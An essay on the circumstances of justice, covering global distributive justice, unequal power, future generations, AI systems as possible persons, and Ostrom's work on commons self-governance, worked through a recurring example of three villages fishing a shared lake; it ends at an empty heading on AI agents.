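The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* traces most of the modern debate about justice between countries to *A Theory of Justice*. Many of the book's critics have asked why equality matters within a state, then argued that the same reasons apply worldwide, an approach Tan describes in *The Boundary of Justice and the Justice of Boundaries*.

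Trade, investment and international rules produce benefits and burdens for people everywhere, and few countries can opt out. In 1979, the American political theorist Charles Beitz argued that this interdependence puts the whole world in the circumstances of justice, so a difference principle should apply to everyone on Earth. He added that even self-sufficient countries would have a reason to share natural resources, since nobody deserves to be born in a country rich in oil.

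Beitz's evidence shows that questions of justice arise between countries, but not which principle should apply. The circumstances of justice give people a reason to look for fair rules, as they did at the lake, and Rawls's own principles for peoples are one possible result. Beitz needed to show that world trade is similar enough to life in one society to justify the same standard. He later relied less on existing cooperation, arguing that people have a claim to be represented in a global original position because they are capable of having a sense of justice and a plan of life.

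Thomas Nagel, another American philosopher, drew a sharper line in 2005 between what people owe fellow citizens and what they owe foreigners. A state enforces its laws in its citizens' name and expects them to accept responsibility for those laws, so Nagel thought citizens could demand a justification for arbitrary inequalities between them. On his view, people owe foreigners humanitarian help but not socioeconomic equality. Lowry (2008), in *Global Justice and Two Kinds of Liberalism*, notes that Nagel saw Rawls's theory as a leading example of this political approach to justice.

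Critics have questioned whether only states have this kind of authority. *Justice, authority, and the world order* (2009) accepts Nagel's premise for the sake of argument but contends that bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) now have it too. *Global Justice in a Globalizing World* similarly argues that there is a coercive system of global institutions. Nagel could answer that the WTO deals with governments and does not claim to act in the name of individuals. But if that were enough, an institution could avoid demands for equality by never claiming to speak for the people it affects.

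The philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni argues that these duties come from reciprocity. Citizens and residents maintain a state by paying taxes, obeying its laws and taking part in its institutions. In return they get security, courts and a stable system of property, without which nobody could get rich. Those who benefit most therefore owe a fair return to everyone else who keeps the system going. To show that these duties don't depend on coercion, he imagines a state that loses its police and army but whose people keep obeying the law. He argues that they would still owe each other a fair share of what they produce together.

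Heaney (2016), in *Revising Sangiovanni's reciprocity-based internationalism*, separates this moral claim from the factual claim that only states depend on such reciprocity. He grants the moral claim and argues for egalitarian obligations across borders. Freeman agrees with Rawls that distributive justice depends on a society's basic institutions, but allows that other standards of economic justice apply to international bodies.

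### A body that only coordinates

Suppose the villages have separate governments and set up a council to decide on which side boats should pass. It has no taxes, police or fishing fleet. The theories differ over what its members owe one another:

| Theory | What follows for the council |
|---|---|
| Rawls | Its rules must be fair to each village as an equal, but it need not make the villages equally rich |
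| Beitz | If the villages' economies are interdependent, their residents already have claims to a fairer share of wealth, and the council is one of the institutions they can judge by its effects |
| Nagel | It creates no duty to reduce inequality, and the villages may bargain over the rules as long as they respect basic rights and humanitarian duties |
| Sangiovanni | Members owe one another a fair return for what each contributes to the council, which is much less than fellow citizens owe one another |

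If the council began to limit catches, fine individual fishers and pay for harbours, Sangiovanni's theory would require more of its members, because they would be producing more together. Nagel's would require more only if the council also exercised its power in the name of the people it governed. In 2006 the philosophers Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel proposed an intermediate standard, under which a body that makes consequential rules may have to give some weight to the interests of everyone those rules affect, even where equality is not required.

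The passing rule may suit one village's harbour better than another's, so even this council decides who is disadvantaged. Maffettone (2014), in *Reciprocity, Equality and International Justice*, argues that inequality between countries matters partly because it shapes international institutions. A rich village with most of the boats could start keeping right before the council met, and the others would then have to follow or risk a collision.

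## What happens when some parties are much weaker or stronger than others?

A rich village that settles the passing rule before the council meets still has to share the water with its neighbours. Hume and Rawls assumed that everyone is in roughly this position, differing in strength and wealth but unable to dominate the rest. Philosophers call this condition *rough equality of power*. It gives a stronger party two reasons to accept common rules. Weaker parties can hurt it if it takes too much, and they can help it if they cooperate. Without rough equality, the people who most need protection seem to lose their claim to it.

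### Hume's powerless creatures

Hume imagined rational creatures living among humans, but so weak in body and mind that they could never resist or make anyone feel their resentment. He thought humans should treat them gently out of *humanity*, meaning something close to benevolence, but would owe them no justice. The creatures could own nothing, since they would have to hand over whatever humans wanted. Hume did not count this relationship as a society.

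Hume thought animals were plainly in this position. His other examples are less clear. Europeans, he wrote, were "tempted" to imagine themselves as far above the Indians as humans are above animals, and abandoned justice and even humanity in dealing with them. Men in many countries had joined together to reduce women to something like slavery, though Hume believed that women could usually break up the men's alliance by persuasion and charm. He seems to criticise the Europeans for misjudging their own superiority. If they had really been so superior, his argument would leave only humanity to restrain them.

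Readers disagree about whom else the argument covers. Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, reports that Martha Nussbaum takes it to exclude people with disabilities as well as women and animals. Simon Hope replies that Hume wrote of a separate species, which suggests Hume did not think humans could be so unequal to one another. Brian Barry pointed out that humans might themselves be the weak species if they met one with far better technology.

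Power becomes unequal if one of the three villages also owns a much larger lake, where each boat earns 12 coins however many go out. A boat on the shared lake earns 11 at most, so this village leaves the shared lake to the other two. They agree to send three boats each, and each village earns 18 coins. The rich village needs no deal with them, and they can no longer punish it by overfishing.

Now suppose the rich village, already independent, also has armed guards whom nobody can resist. Each season the guards seize fish worth 6 coins from each neighbour. On Hume's account, the raids may be cruel, but they are not unjust.

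Zagorac argues that humanity is too unreliable a virtue to restrain the guards. People can feel sympathy for distant strangers and for animals, but they act mainly for those close to them. Relying on humanity also means that the neighbours can only ask for kindness, whereas a right would let them demand that the raids stop.

### Gauthier's bargain

The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier tried to show that self-interest gives people a reason to be just. In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) treats justice as *mutual advantage*, meaning the terms that rational people would all accept because each does better under them.

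Gauthier's theory has no veil of ignorance. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* explains, the parties know their own talents and possessions, and Gauthier does not assume that they care about one another. Each brings whatever it can contribute and refuses any agreement that leaves it worse off. Gauthier thought such people would train themselves to keep agreements with others who do the same, because cheats would find no partners. Jean Hampton doubted this kind of solution, arguing that whatever stops self-interested people from cooperating before they make an agreement should also stop them from keeping it.

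The result depends heavily on the baseline. The economist James Buchanan started from what people would get if they did not cooperate, and John Harsanyi from what they would get if they carried out their threats. The raids show why Gauthier rejected both. Suppose the guards cost the rich village 4 coins a season, so it keeps 8 of the 12 coins it seizes. If each neighbour paid it 5 coins to stay away, the rich village would have 10 coins, and each neighbour would keep 13 instead of 12. These payments are protection money, but they look like a fair bargain when the raids are the baseline, because all three villages gain.

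Gauthier therefore excluded from the baseline anything a party gains by making others worse off. He called this condition the *proviso* and took it from Robert Nozick's reading of John Locke. Without the raids, each neighbour has 18 coins and no reason to pay. Gauthier argued that rational people would accept the proviso because cooperation without it tends to be unstable. Such cooperation may depend on an ideology or on one side's lead in technology. The neighbours, for example, would stop paying as soon as they had their own guards.

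Gauthier divides the gain by comparing what each party gains from cooperating with the most it could claim. On the original lake, each village has a baseline of 9 coins, and cooperation can raise their combined earnings from 27 to 36, so the most any village could claim is the whole gain of 9. The equal limit gives each village 3, or one-third of that. If one village gets an extra boat, it gains 6, but the others gain only 1 each, or one-ninth. Gauthier's principle, *maximin relative benefit*, selects the arrangement in which the smallest of these fractions is as large as possible, so it favours the equal limit. In 2013 he stopped describing the problem as a bargain but kept a very similar rule.

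The rule divides only the gain. Suppose one village is so much better at fishing that the baselines are 19, 4 and 4 instead of 9 each, and that the villages can pay one another. The rule gives each village 3 more coins, so they end up with 22, 7 and 7. The proviso would not change this, because nobody used force to get ahead. The proviso also doesn't help much against a party that has no use for the others. Gauthier presents it as something people accept in order to cooperate, and the village with its own lake and guards doesn't want to cooperate.

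### Who gets left out?

If justice is a bargain for mutual advantage, a party must have something to offer, or at least be able to cause trouble. Some people with severe disabilities can do neither, nor can most animals. Nussbaum and the philosopher Eva Kittay think a theory of justice cannot leave them out. Kittay adds that the parties to the bargain would tend to underestimate the needs of caregivers.

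Defenders of the contract approach have tried to widen it. Lawrence Becker argues that many disabled people already contribute, and that many more could do so with suitable support, so society gains by paying for that support. For those who could never contribute, he proposes a common insurance scheme that gives decent care to anyone who needs it. But people who know they are healthy would want to pay less than people who are already disabled. They would agree to equal premiums only if they did not know their own condition, and the parties in Gauthier's theory do know it.

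Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis argue that agreements depend on trust, and that someone who relies on others for care can help build it. This greatly broadens what counts as a contribution, but a person's standing still depends on what they provide.

Animals can gain protection through their owners. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains Andrew Cohen's work with a case in which Bob makes an agreement with Jane only if she accepts duties to his dog, Rosko. If she then harms Rosko, she wrongs the dog as well as Bob. But a stray that nobody loves would not have this protection.

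In her 2014 doctoral thesis, *The circumstances of justice*, Ashley Taylor rejects the accounts of Hobbes, Hume and Rawls because they exclude people and fail to explain trust. Her own conditions for justice are limited scarcity, limited human understanding and *solidarity*, which combines a joint interest, identification with a group, a disposition to empathy and mutual trust. A weak person can belong to such a group, but a community may feel no solidarity with a minority it despises, even though that minority badly needs justice.

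Andreou (2017), in *Advantage, Restraint, and the Circumstances of Justice*, challenges the Humean argument. She grants, for the sake of argument, that justice has a point wherever everyone would benefit from rules of restraint about who is entitled to what. She then uses an example from John Stuart Mill to argue that such rules can benefit everyone even without rough equality of power or a conflict of ends.

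The raids illustrate her point about power. Suppose the guards seize everything they find. The neighbours then catch only what they can eat on the water, and the guards come home with nothing. If the rich village promised to take no more than a quarter of the catch, the neighbours would have a reason to fish for more. They would earn 36 coins between them and hand over 9. Both villages would gain from the restraint, though the neighbours would still be helpless. So Hume was wrong to call restraint "totally useless" between such unequal parties. But a rule that lets the strong take a quarter of other people's fish is hardly just, so mutual advantage can arise without equality and still leave the weak with bad terms.

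### Taking power out of the argument

Rawls's veil of ignorance hides unequal bargaining power, so a delegate would reject the raids just as she would reject barring a village from the lake. This reply still assumes the circumstances of justice, since the delegates know that their society meets those conditions. The rich village could object that it was never in those circumstances with its neighbours, so it has no need to go behind the veil. Rawls could answer with Estlund's distinction between needing rules and being subject to a standard. A village with irresistible guards may feel no need for fair rules, but that doesn't show its raids are fair.

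The veil also protects only those the delegates represent. Rawls included young children, because they have the capacity to develop a sense of justice. He put off the question of people who permanently lack that capacity, and left animals out.

A different reply is to read justice as *reciprocity*, under which everyone benefits compared with an equal starting point. *Fair Terms of Social Cooperation among Equals* (Otsuka, 2023) puts Rawls's idea of society as a fair system of cooperation before his ideas about equality. Rawls placed reciprocity between impartiality, which he described as being moved by the general good, and mutual advantage, which requires everyone to gain compared with their present or expected situation. The villages with baselines of 19, 4 and 4 would measure their gains from an equal starting point of 9 coins each and end up with 12 each. The best fishers would lose 7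 coins compared with having no agreement, and Rawls accepted that people with large properties might lose a great deal.

Otsuka adds that an equal start is not enough either. He imagines surfers who had the same opportunities as everyone else but chose not to work. When they get hungry, employers offer them sweatshop wages. Both sides gain, yet the employers are exploiting the surfers' need. Reciprocity therefore requires more of the strong than Gauthier's theory does. But both views hold that justice regulates cooperation, so both have the same problem with people who cannot cooperate.

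Barry went further and defended justice as impartiality. Following T. M. Scanlon, he asked which principles nobody could reasonably reject, whatever their bargaining strength. Justice then applies even between parties of very unequal power, though scarcity and conflicting claims still give them something to settle. The raids are clearly unjust on this view. A follower of Gauthier would object that it gives the rich village no reason to comply unless the village already wants to treat its neighbours fairly. This objection is serious if the aim is to predict whether the strong will keep to a rule, but much weaker against a view about what they owe the weak.

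### People who are not born yet

People living two centuries from now have even less power than Hume's creatures. The living can ruin the lake for them, and they can neither retaliate nor offer anything in exchange for protecting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* observes that people whose lives do not overlap cannot cooperate, so it may seem that justice does not apply between them.

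Suppose the villages can earn 36 coins a season forever, or 60 coins a season for thirty years until the lake is empty. If the present villagers care only about the next thirty years, emptying the lake is a mutual gain for everyone who has a say.

Because generations overlap, people have some reason to consider those who come after them. Otsuka describes pensions as cooperation between overlapping generations, in which people of working age support the old and are later supported themselves. Villagers who empty the lake may have nobody able to feed them when they are old. But this gives them no reason to worry about damage that appears after they die. If they bury waste that starts to leak after 150 years, they will be dead before any victim could withhold their pensions.

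Rawls's answer was the *just savings principle*. The Seven Pillars Institute's *Just Savings Principle* describes it as a duty to save enough material capital to maintain just institutions over time. Once those institutions were secure, further saving could stop, because Rawls did not ask each generation to make the next as rich as possible. The duty he proposed to assist other peoples has a similar end point. The savings principle also limits redistribution. Without it, Tremmel (2013) notes, a generation could help its own poor by saving nothing for later ones.

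Rawls found it hard to explain why the parties in the original position would choose such a principle. He assumed that they all belong to one generation but do not know which. They want as much as possible for themselves, and nothing they decide can change what their ancestors did, so they seem to have no reason to save. Mogensen's *The good news about just saving* calls this the deepest obstacle for Rawls's approach.

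A small example shows the problem. Suppose a generation can give up 4 coins' worth of fish, which leaves the next generation 6 coins better off:

| | First generation | Every later generation |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody saves** | 36 | 36 |
| **Everybody saves** | 32 | 38 |

Whatever their ancestors did, the parties have 4 more coins if they don't save. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls tried to give them a reason to save by assuming that they care about their descendants. According to Pomona College's course notes, *Rawls's informal presentation* (2012), this concern reaches only the next two generations, so the parties would have no reason to forbid pollution that poisons the third. The assumption also fits badly with Rawls's wish not to base his principles on affection.

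Rawls later proposed that the parties should choose the principle they would want all earlier generations to have followed. They then choose between the two rows of the table, and saving is better for every generation except the first, which gives up 4 coins and inherits nothing. Critics object that this ignores the first generation. Picchio, in *Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth* (2024), argues that the objection disappears once we describe the parties' reasoning properly. The table also shows why Rawls did not apply his difference principle between generations. The first generation is the worst off if everybody saves, so a rule that favoured the worst off would forbid saving.

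At least the veil of ignorance makes it irrelevant that future people cannot bargain, because nobody bargains behind it. In *Justice and Future Generations*, Hubin even thought it arbitrary to imagine a meeting of everyone alive at one time, and better to imagine a single person who did not know their own place.

A deeper problem is that the choice to conserve also affects who is born. If the villages stop overfishing, people will take different jobs, meet different partners and have different children. Someone born in a village with an empty lake might never have existed if her ancestors had fished less. She therefore has no baseline of what she would otherwise have had, and can't easily say that they made her worse off. Philosophers call this the *non-identity problem*. *The Intergenerational Original Position* (2017) argues that filling the original position with people from one generation,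 actual people from several generations, or all possible people can't both avoid this problem and give acceptable principles.

Taylor concludes that duties to future people fall outside distributive justice, even on her broader account. She treats them as imperfect moral duties, which leave some freedom over how and when to fulfil them, though she thinks the law can still give them effect. Brandstedt (2020), in *The savings problem in the original position*, prefers to keep the question within justice and revise Rawls's model.

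Rawls's list of the circumstances of justice begins with people living at the same time, and different generations do not. If the just savings principle is a principle of justice, then justice can apply between parties who are not in those circumstances with each other. This conclusion seems better than the alternative, which is that burying the waste would be unjust if it leaked next year but not if it leaked after everyone now alive had died.

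### Artificial persons

Humans are the strong party in all these cases except Barry's. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) consider AI systems that might not need human cooperation. They start from Rawls's view that someone counts as a person in politics if they have two "moral powers", the capacities for a sense of justice and for forming and pursuing a conception of the good. They argue that neither power requires *sentience*, the ability to have experiences that feel good or bad, so an AI system with both powers would be a person with valid claims on society even if it felt nothing. They do not think present systems have these powers, and they expect developers would have to build them in deliberately.

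Such a system could cooperate on fair terms. But Rawls's circumstances of justice also make cooperation necessary, and an AI may not need to cooperate. It could split into many copies, merge them again, restore itself from a backup and survive indefinitely. It would need computing power and energy, not food and shelter. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar recall Aristotle's remark that a god has no need to live in a city, and ask whether the same could be true of artificial persons.

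They leave this open, and the answer may differ from one condition to another. An AI that could copy itself would upset rough equality of power, because one party could become a million. Copying would not obviously end scarcity, since every copy needs chips and electricity, which humans also want. But if an AI could take what it needed, like the village with the guards, conflict over electricity would give it no reason of its own to share.

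Copying also undermines one person, one vote, because nobody could say how many persons there were. The veil of ignorance becomes harder to use too, because humans may be unable to imagine the position of a being with no inner life. An AI trained on human writing, however, might understand the human position fairly well.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar consider four responses: adding sentience to Rawls's definition of a person, abandoning the definition, giving artificial persons the same rights as humans, or accepting them as persons and working out new principles. They tentatively choose the last. They argue that adding sentience would force a disputed theory of consciousness on citizens who reasonably reject it, and that equal treatment would ignore how differently humans and artificial persons live. They suspect that Rawls's principles would no longer hold after such a change in the facts,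 and that people would have to go back to more basic ideas of fairness, equality and freedom.

On their view, an artificial person's claims come from its moral powers, so it would have those claims even if it needed no one. By the same reasoning, humans would keep their claims on a far more powerful AI, contrary to Hume's argument. They do not say what the new principles would be, or settle whether humans and artificial persons should share one constitution or deal with each other as separate peoples, as in Rawls's law of peoples. They recommend that researchers measure how close AI systems are to having the two moral powers, so that societies can decide whether to create artificial persons before anyone does.

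## When can users of a shared resource govern it themselves?

None of the three villages on the original lake can overpower the other two, and they may have no government above them to fine cheats. If they fish season after season, they can still hold one another to two boats each, but only if they care enough about later seasons.

### How much must the future count?

Suppose again that if any village breaks the limit, all three go back to three boats for good. Game theorists call this plan a *grim trigger*. Let *d* be the value a village puts on a coin next season compared with a coin now. It is below 1 if the villagers are impatient or think the lake or the agreement may not last.

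As before, cheating brings a village 4 extra coins now and costs it 3 coins in each later season. At today's value those losses are 3*d* + 3*d*² + 3*d*³ and so on, which adds up to 3*d*/(1 − *d*). Cheating does not pay if

4 ≤ 3*d*/(1 − *d*), which means *d* ≥ 4/7, or about 0.57.

The next season must count for at least four-sevenths as much as the present one. (This is the earlier condition of one and a third further seasons in another form.)

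The same reasoning works for any number of villages, *n*, if boats can fish part-time. Six boats in total is still best, so each village sends 6/*n* boats and earns 36/*n* coins. A cheat does best by sending 3(*n* + 1)/*n* boats, which earns it 9(*n* + 1)²/*n*² coins. After the agreement collapses, each village earns 144/(*n* + 1)² coins. The villages can sustain the agreement if *d* is at least the extra earnings from cheating divided by the difference between a cheat's earnings and a village's earnings after the collapse. This simplifies to (*n* + 1)²/((*n* + 1)² + 4*n*).

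| Villages | Each earns under the limit | A cheat earns for one season | Each earns after the collapse | Lowest *d* that works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 20.3 | 16 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 12 | 16 | 9 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 10.9 | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 9.2 | 0.01 | 0.96 |

One village among ten can triple its earnings for a season by cheating, so members of larger groups need more patience. For the thousand people in Hume's meadow example, the patience threshold would be above 0.99.

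The calculation assumes that every village learns of any cheating before the next season. The villages don't need to know who cheated, because the punishment falls on everyone. But if the news arrives one season late, a cheat collects the 4 extra coins twice before the losses begin, and the threshold for three villages rises from 0.57 to about 0.76, the same increase as going from three villages to ten. Bad weather can also set off a permanent punishment that nobody deserved, because a poor catch can look like the result of cheating. If the villages can identify the cheat, they can fine that village alone and keep the agreement.

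In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the American political scientist Elinor Ostrom criticised models like this one for assuming that information takes no effort to get. In the long-lasting arrangements she studied, people put a lot of effort into watching one another.

### Hardin's two remedies

In 1968 the American ecologist Garrett Hardin described a pasture open to every herdsman. The herdsmen keep adding cows for the same reason that the villages add boats, until they ruin the pasture. Hardin called this the tragedy of the commons. He thought the main ways to prevent it were to turn the pasture into private property or to keep it public and have the state ration its use.

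Ostrom accepted that such models predict well when users do not communicate, have little trust in one another and cannot make binding agreements. She thought the Pacific sardine fishery collapsed under these conditions. But people who live beside the same pasture for decades can talk, learn whom to trust and change the rules. She collected cases, some centuries old, in which users had done so without dividing up the resource or handing it to the state.

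The self-governance Ostrom described is not always purely local. Pumpers who shared groundwater basins near Los Angeles used the courts to help settle how much water each could take. They could then trade these rights, though nobody owned the basins. Ostrom claimed that private ownership and central control are not the only remedies, but she did not think users always succeed. Hardin later said he should have written about an "unmanaged" commons.

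### Counting cows in Törbel

Törbel is a village of about 600 people in the Swiss Alps. The anthropologist Robert Netting studied its records, and Haller and colleagues say his work strongly influenced the debate around Ostrom's book. In 1483, residents signed articles founding an association to regulate their shared summer pasture, forests and waste land. Buying land in the village did not give an outsider any right to use these shared areas.

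A rule from 1517 forbids citizens to send more cows to the summer pasture than they can feed through the winter. Winter hay comes from privately owned meadows, so each family's land limits its use of the common land. Netting found the rule still in force more than four centuries later.

The quota takes little extra work or money to enforce. All the cows go up the mountain together, and herdsmen must count them straight away because each family's share of the summer's cheese depends on how many it sent. A local official can fine anyone who exceeds the quota and keep half the money. These fines help pay for enforcement in Törbel, whereas the three villages on the lake had trouble deciding who would pay their warden.

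All citizens vote on the village statutes. The cattle owners meet every year to choose officials and discuss policy, and they contribute labour or fees for maintenance, usually in proportion to the number of cattle they own. When the village needs timber, a forester marks the trees and teams of households cut them into roughly equal piles. Because the teams then distribute the piles by lottery, each has good reason to make them equal.

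The villagers had owned their gardens, vineyards and grainfields privately for centuries, so they knew the alternative to common property. Netting thought common ownership suited land that produces little per acre, has unreliable yields, is hard to improve and is useful only in large tracts. Dividing a mountain pasture into hundreds of strips might leave some families without grass in a dry year.

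The pasture survived partly because of good rules and partly because late marriage, emigration and high rates of celibacy held down the number of people who depended on it. Overgrazing was rare elsewhere in the Alps, but it occurred where several villages used one pasture without common rules.

### Too many nets in Mawelle

The fishers of Mawelle, in southern Sri Lanka, had ingenious rules for sharing their beach but still ended up with far too many nets. They used beach seines, nets half a mile long that take at least eight people to haul in. The beach had room for only two nets at a time, and some places and hours were much better than others, so the fishers rotated the nets to give each a turn at the best spot at dawn. The anthropologist Paul Alexander lived there for two years and never saw a dispute about whose turn it was, although the village was violent in other ways.

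The rules did not limit the number of nets. Eight people owned each net, so with twenty nets one share brought in 1/160 of the yearly catch. If a man with one share died and his two sons divided it, each son got 1/320. If one son kept the share and the other joined in building a twenty-first net, each got 1/168. The new net gave the family more and everyone else slightly less, as an extra boat does on the lake.

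A 1933 law limited Mawelle to the 32 nets then in use. Around 1940, a new road and an ice factory made fresh fish much more valuable, and fishers wanted more nets. Some asked officials to enforce the limit, but others persuaded the officials not to. There were 71 nets by 1945 and about 100 by 1971, when fishers used the average net only seven times that year. Ostrom reports that 20 to 30 nets would have been enough. Each net cost about three times an average household's annual income.

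Mawelle's fishers could agree to take turns because everyone gained from an orderly queue, but limiting the number of nets meant telling particular sons they could not have one. The fishers could not enforce such a limit themselves, and the state, which could have, gave in to pressure.

### Eight principles

Ostrom compared the arrangements that had lasted and found that their rules differed a great deal. Spanish farmers, for instance, shared water in different ways in neighbouring valleys. But the arrangements had eight features in common, which she called *design principles*. On the lake they would look like this:

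1. **Clear boundaries.** Everyone knows which villages may fish and which waters the rules cover.
2. **Rules that fit the place.** The limit suits this lake and its fish, and villages that catch more also do more of the upkeep.
3. **A say in the rules.** Most people who have to follow the rules can take part in changing them.
4. **Monitoring.** Wardens check the boats and the fish stock, and they are either fishers themselves or answerable to the fishers.
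5. **Graduated sanctions.** A first small offence brings a small penalty, and serious or repeated ones bring larger penalties.
6. **Cheap ways to settle disputes.** Two villages that disagree about a count can get a quick decision nearby.
7. **Freedom to organise.** Outside governments do not challenge the villages' right to make their own rules.
8. **Nested organisations.** If the lake is part of a larger river system, the lake council belongs to a larger body that deals with the whole river.

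The fifth principle is very different from the grim trigger. In the Japanese village of Hirano, a guard patrolling the closed common land once found thirty people, including the heads of leading households, cutting poles for their vegetable trellises. They thought the headman had set the opening day too late and that they would lose their crops if they waited. The village made them donate to the local school, whereas under a grim trigger it would have abandoned the commons.

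Mild penalties can be enough because most users are willing to obey if others do. Ostrom borrowed the term *quasi-voluntary compliance* from Margaret Levi's work on taxpayers, who mostly pay without direct force but want to know that the state catches those who don't. Even a small fine shows other users that offenders are being caught. If many offences went unpunished, even willing users would start to feel foolish for obeying.

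These principles describe arrangements that already exist. Ostrom also asked when users would create them in the first place. She thought it most likely when most users:

- agree that they will be harmed if nothing changes;
- expect a proposed rule to affect them in similar ways;
- care about using the resource far into the future;
- can get information, change the rules and enforce them at low cost;
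- already trust one another to return favours;
- belong to a fairly small and stable group.

Ostrom, in *Reformulating the Commons*, adds that users have little reason to organise if the resource is beyond saving, or so plentiful that rules would hardly improve it. Her condition is close to the moderate scarcity that Hume and Rawls used to explain when justice applies, but she used it to predict when people will make rules.

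### Talking and fining in the laboratory

Thomas Hobbes wrote that covenants without the sword are only words. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) tested this claim with groups of eight students, who repeatedly divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared one whose return per token fell as the group invested more in it. Some groups could talk, either once or before every round. Others could not talk, but each player could pay a fee to fine another. A third set could talk once and then fine one another.

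When players had plenty of tokens and could neither talk nor fine, they got about 21 per cent of the greatest possible gain from the shared investment. One discussion raised this to about 55 per cent, and repeated discussions to about 73 per cent. Fining without talking raised it to 37 per cent, but only 9 per cent was left after subtracting fees and fines. Groups that talked once and chose to adopt fines did best, with 93 per cent, or 90 per cent after these costs.

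Talking helped even though it changed nobody's payoffs, so Hobbes was wrong about words in this setting. Fines worked well only after players had agreed on what the fines were for. The 90 per cent figure should be read with some caution, because groups that choose to adopt fines may be more cooperative to begin with. Students playing for small sums also don't face the temptation of a farmer who could save a year's crop by stealing water.

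### What happened in 77 communities

In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) examined 91 studies published after Ostrom's book, which they found through databases, a specialist library and references in other studies. They rated each study from 1 (strongly against Ostrom's design principles) to 5 (strongly for them). The average was 3.73, but nine mainly theoretical studies averaged only 2.33, which suggests that much of the criticism came from argument rather than fieldwork.

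They also coded 77 individual cases as successes or failures and recorded which principles were present. Many case reports didn't mention every principle, so the totals vary:

| Principle | Successes where present | Successes where absent |
|---|---|---|
| Clear rules on who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Users can help change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
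| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Government respects the right to organise | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| Nested organisations | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

Every principle was more common among the successes. The link was weakest for nested organisations, where chance could more easily explain the difference. The figures for monitors suggest that it matters a great deal whom a guard works for. In one forest in Nepal, users hired, paid and supervised the guards. In another, the local authorities paid the guards, users did not supervise them, and people were starting to cut too much timber.

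Cox and colleagues proposed splitting some principles into parts. For example, they separated watching the users from watching the resource. The villages on the lake could count every boat correctly and still miss a disease that was killing the fish.

### Does following the principles cause success?

A strong association between the principles and success does not show that adopting them would rescue a failing commons. Sara Singleton and Michael Taylor argued that the successful groups were able to set up good rules because they were already communities of people who depended on one another. If so, the same rules might not work if a government copied them into a village without such ties.

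The condition of a resource can also affect whether its users monitor it. Cox and colleagues describe a study of 95 community forests in India by Arun Agrawal and Ashwini Chhatre, who found that forests with guards were in worse condition. Agrawal and Chhatre thought this was because villagers hire guards when their forest is in poor condition. But an earlier study, also in the Indian Himalaya, found that forests did better the more months a guard worked.

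The choice of cases is another problem. Ostrom picked some of her cases because they had lasted. She compared them with failures, which helps, but nobody knows how many medieval villages ruined their pastures and left no records. Cox and colleagues could review only the communities that researchers had chosen to write about, and they relied on those researchers' judgements of what had succeeded.

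Some critics think the principles are too rigid. Herders in the African Sahel move with the rain and negotiate access to one another's land as they need it, so a fixed boundary might harm them. In part of Zimbabwe, villagers sharing water preferred long discussions to fines. Limits on access may be looser than Ostrom's wording suggests, but these examples don't show that a commons can do without them or without a way to deal with offenders.

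Outside markets can also disrupt rules that once worked. In Papua New Guinea, coral reefs near a market were more likely to be overfished, much as Mawelle's troubles grew with the road and the ice factory. Users may also care less about keeping a rule once they can earn a living elsewhere.

The effect of scale is harder to judge. The largest of Ostrom's cases had about 15,000 users, and each lay within one country. Cox and colleagues thought some principles, such as fair sharing of costs and cheap dispute resolution, might apply to larger systems, but they did not test this. Australia has nonetheless moved from local conservation groups of 20 to 30 members to regional bodies that represent hundreds of thousands of people. At that size, most members will never meet, so they can't rely on knowing one another's reputations.

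### Do users have to be alike?

Ostrom wrote that none of her long-lived cases involved users who differed greatly in wealth, skills, ethnicity or other ways that could strongly divide them. Those cases therefore provide little evidence about whether very different people could do as well. In later work she treated differences in wealth, interests and culture separately, as they can have different effects.

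Inequality of wealth can make it easier to start an institution. Suppose a warden for the lake costs 4 coins a season. Under the equal limit, each village gains only 3 coins from the agreement, so none would hire him alone. A village with the right to a third boat would gain 6 coins and could pay him by itself. It would end up with 11 coins and the others with 10 each, all above the baseline of 9. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that someone with a large enough stake may provide a common good for everybody. But inequality can also make people less willing to cooperate. Pranab Bardhan's study of 48 irrigation communities in southern India found less cooperation where land was more unequally distributed.

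Conflicting interests seem to be the most direct obstacle to self-governance. In Bodrum, on the Turkish coast, six groups competed for the same fish. They included small-boat fishers, trawler crews, spear-fishers and charter-boat operators feeding their passengers. Almost any limit on equipment or fishing grounds would have favoured one group over another. The fishers' cooperative had disappeared by 1983, and overfishing continued.

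People may also disagree about what the problem is. Water users in California's Mojave Desert had courts, elections and a public water agency, but could not agree whether they shared one underground basin or several, or whether water was short everywhere. The agency treated the whole region as a single basin and tried to settle everyone's rights in one lawsuit. After years of conflict, it suspended the lawsuit in 1974 with no limit on pumping in place.

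Groups from different cultures don't necessarily have conflicting interests. Two religious groups that share a lake may both want it to have fish in twenty years. Ostrom thought what mattered was whether such groups understand the resource, the rules and one another's promises in similar ways. Newcomers may learn the existing rules or ignore them. In 2001, George Varughese and Ostrom reported on 18 groups of forest users in Nepal whose members differed in wealth, location and social background. None of these differences reliably prevented cooperation, and some groups had designed rules to deal with them. Eighteen groups are too few to settle the matter, but they show that users can cooperate without being alike.

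### AI agents on the lake

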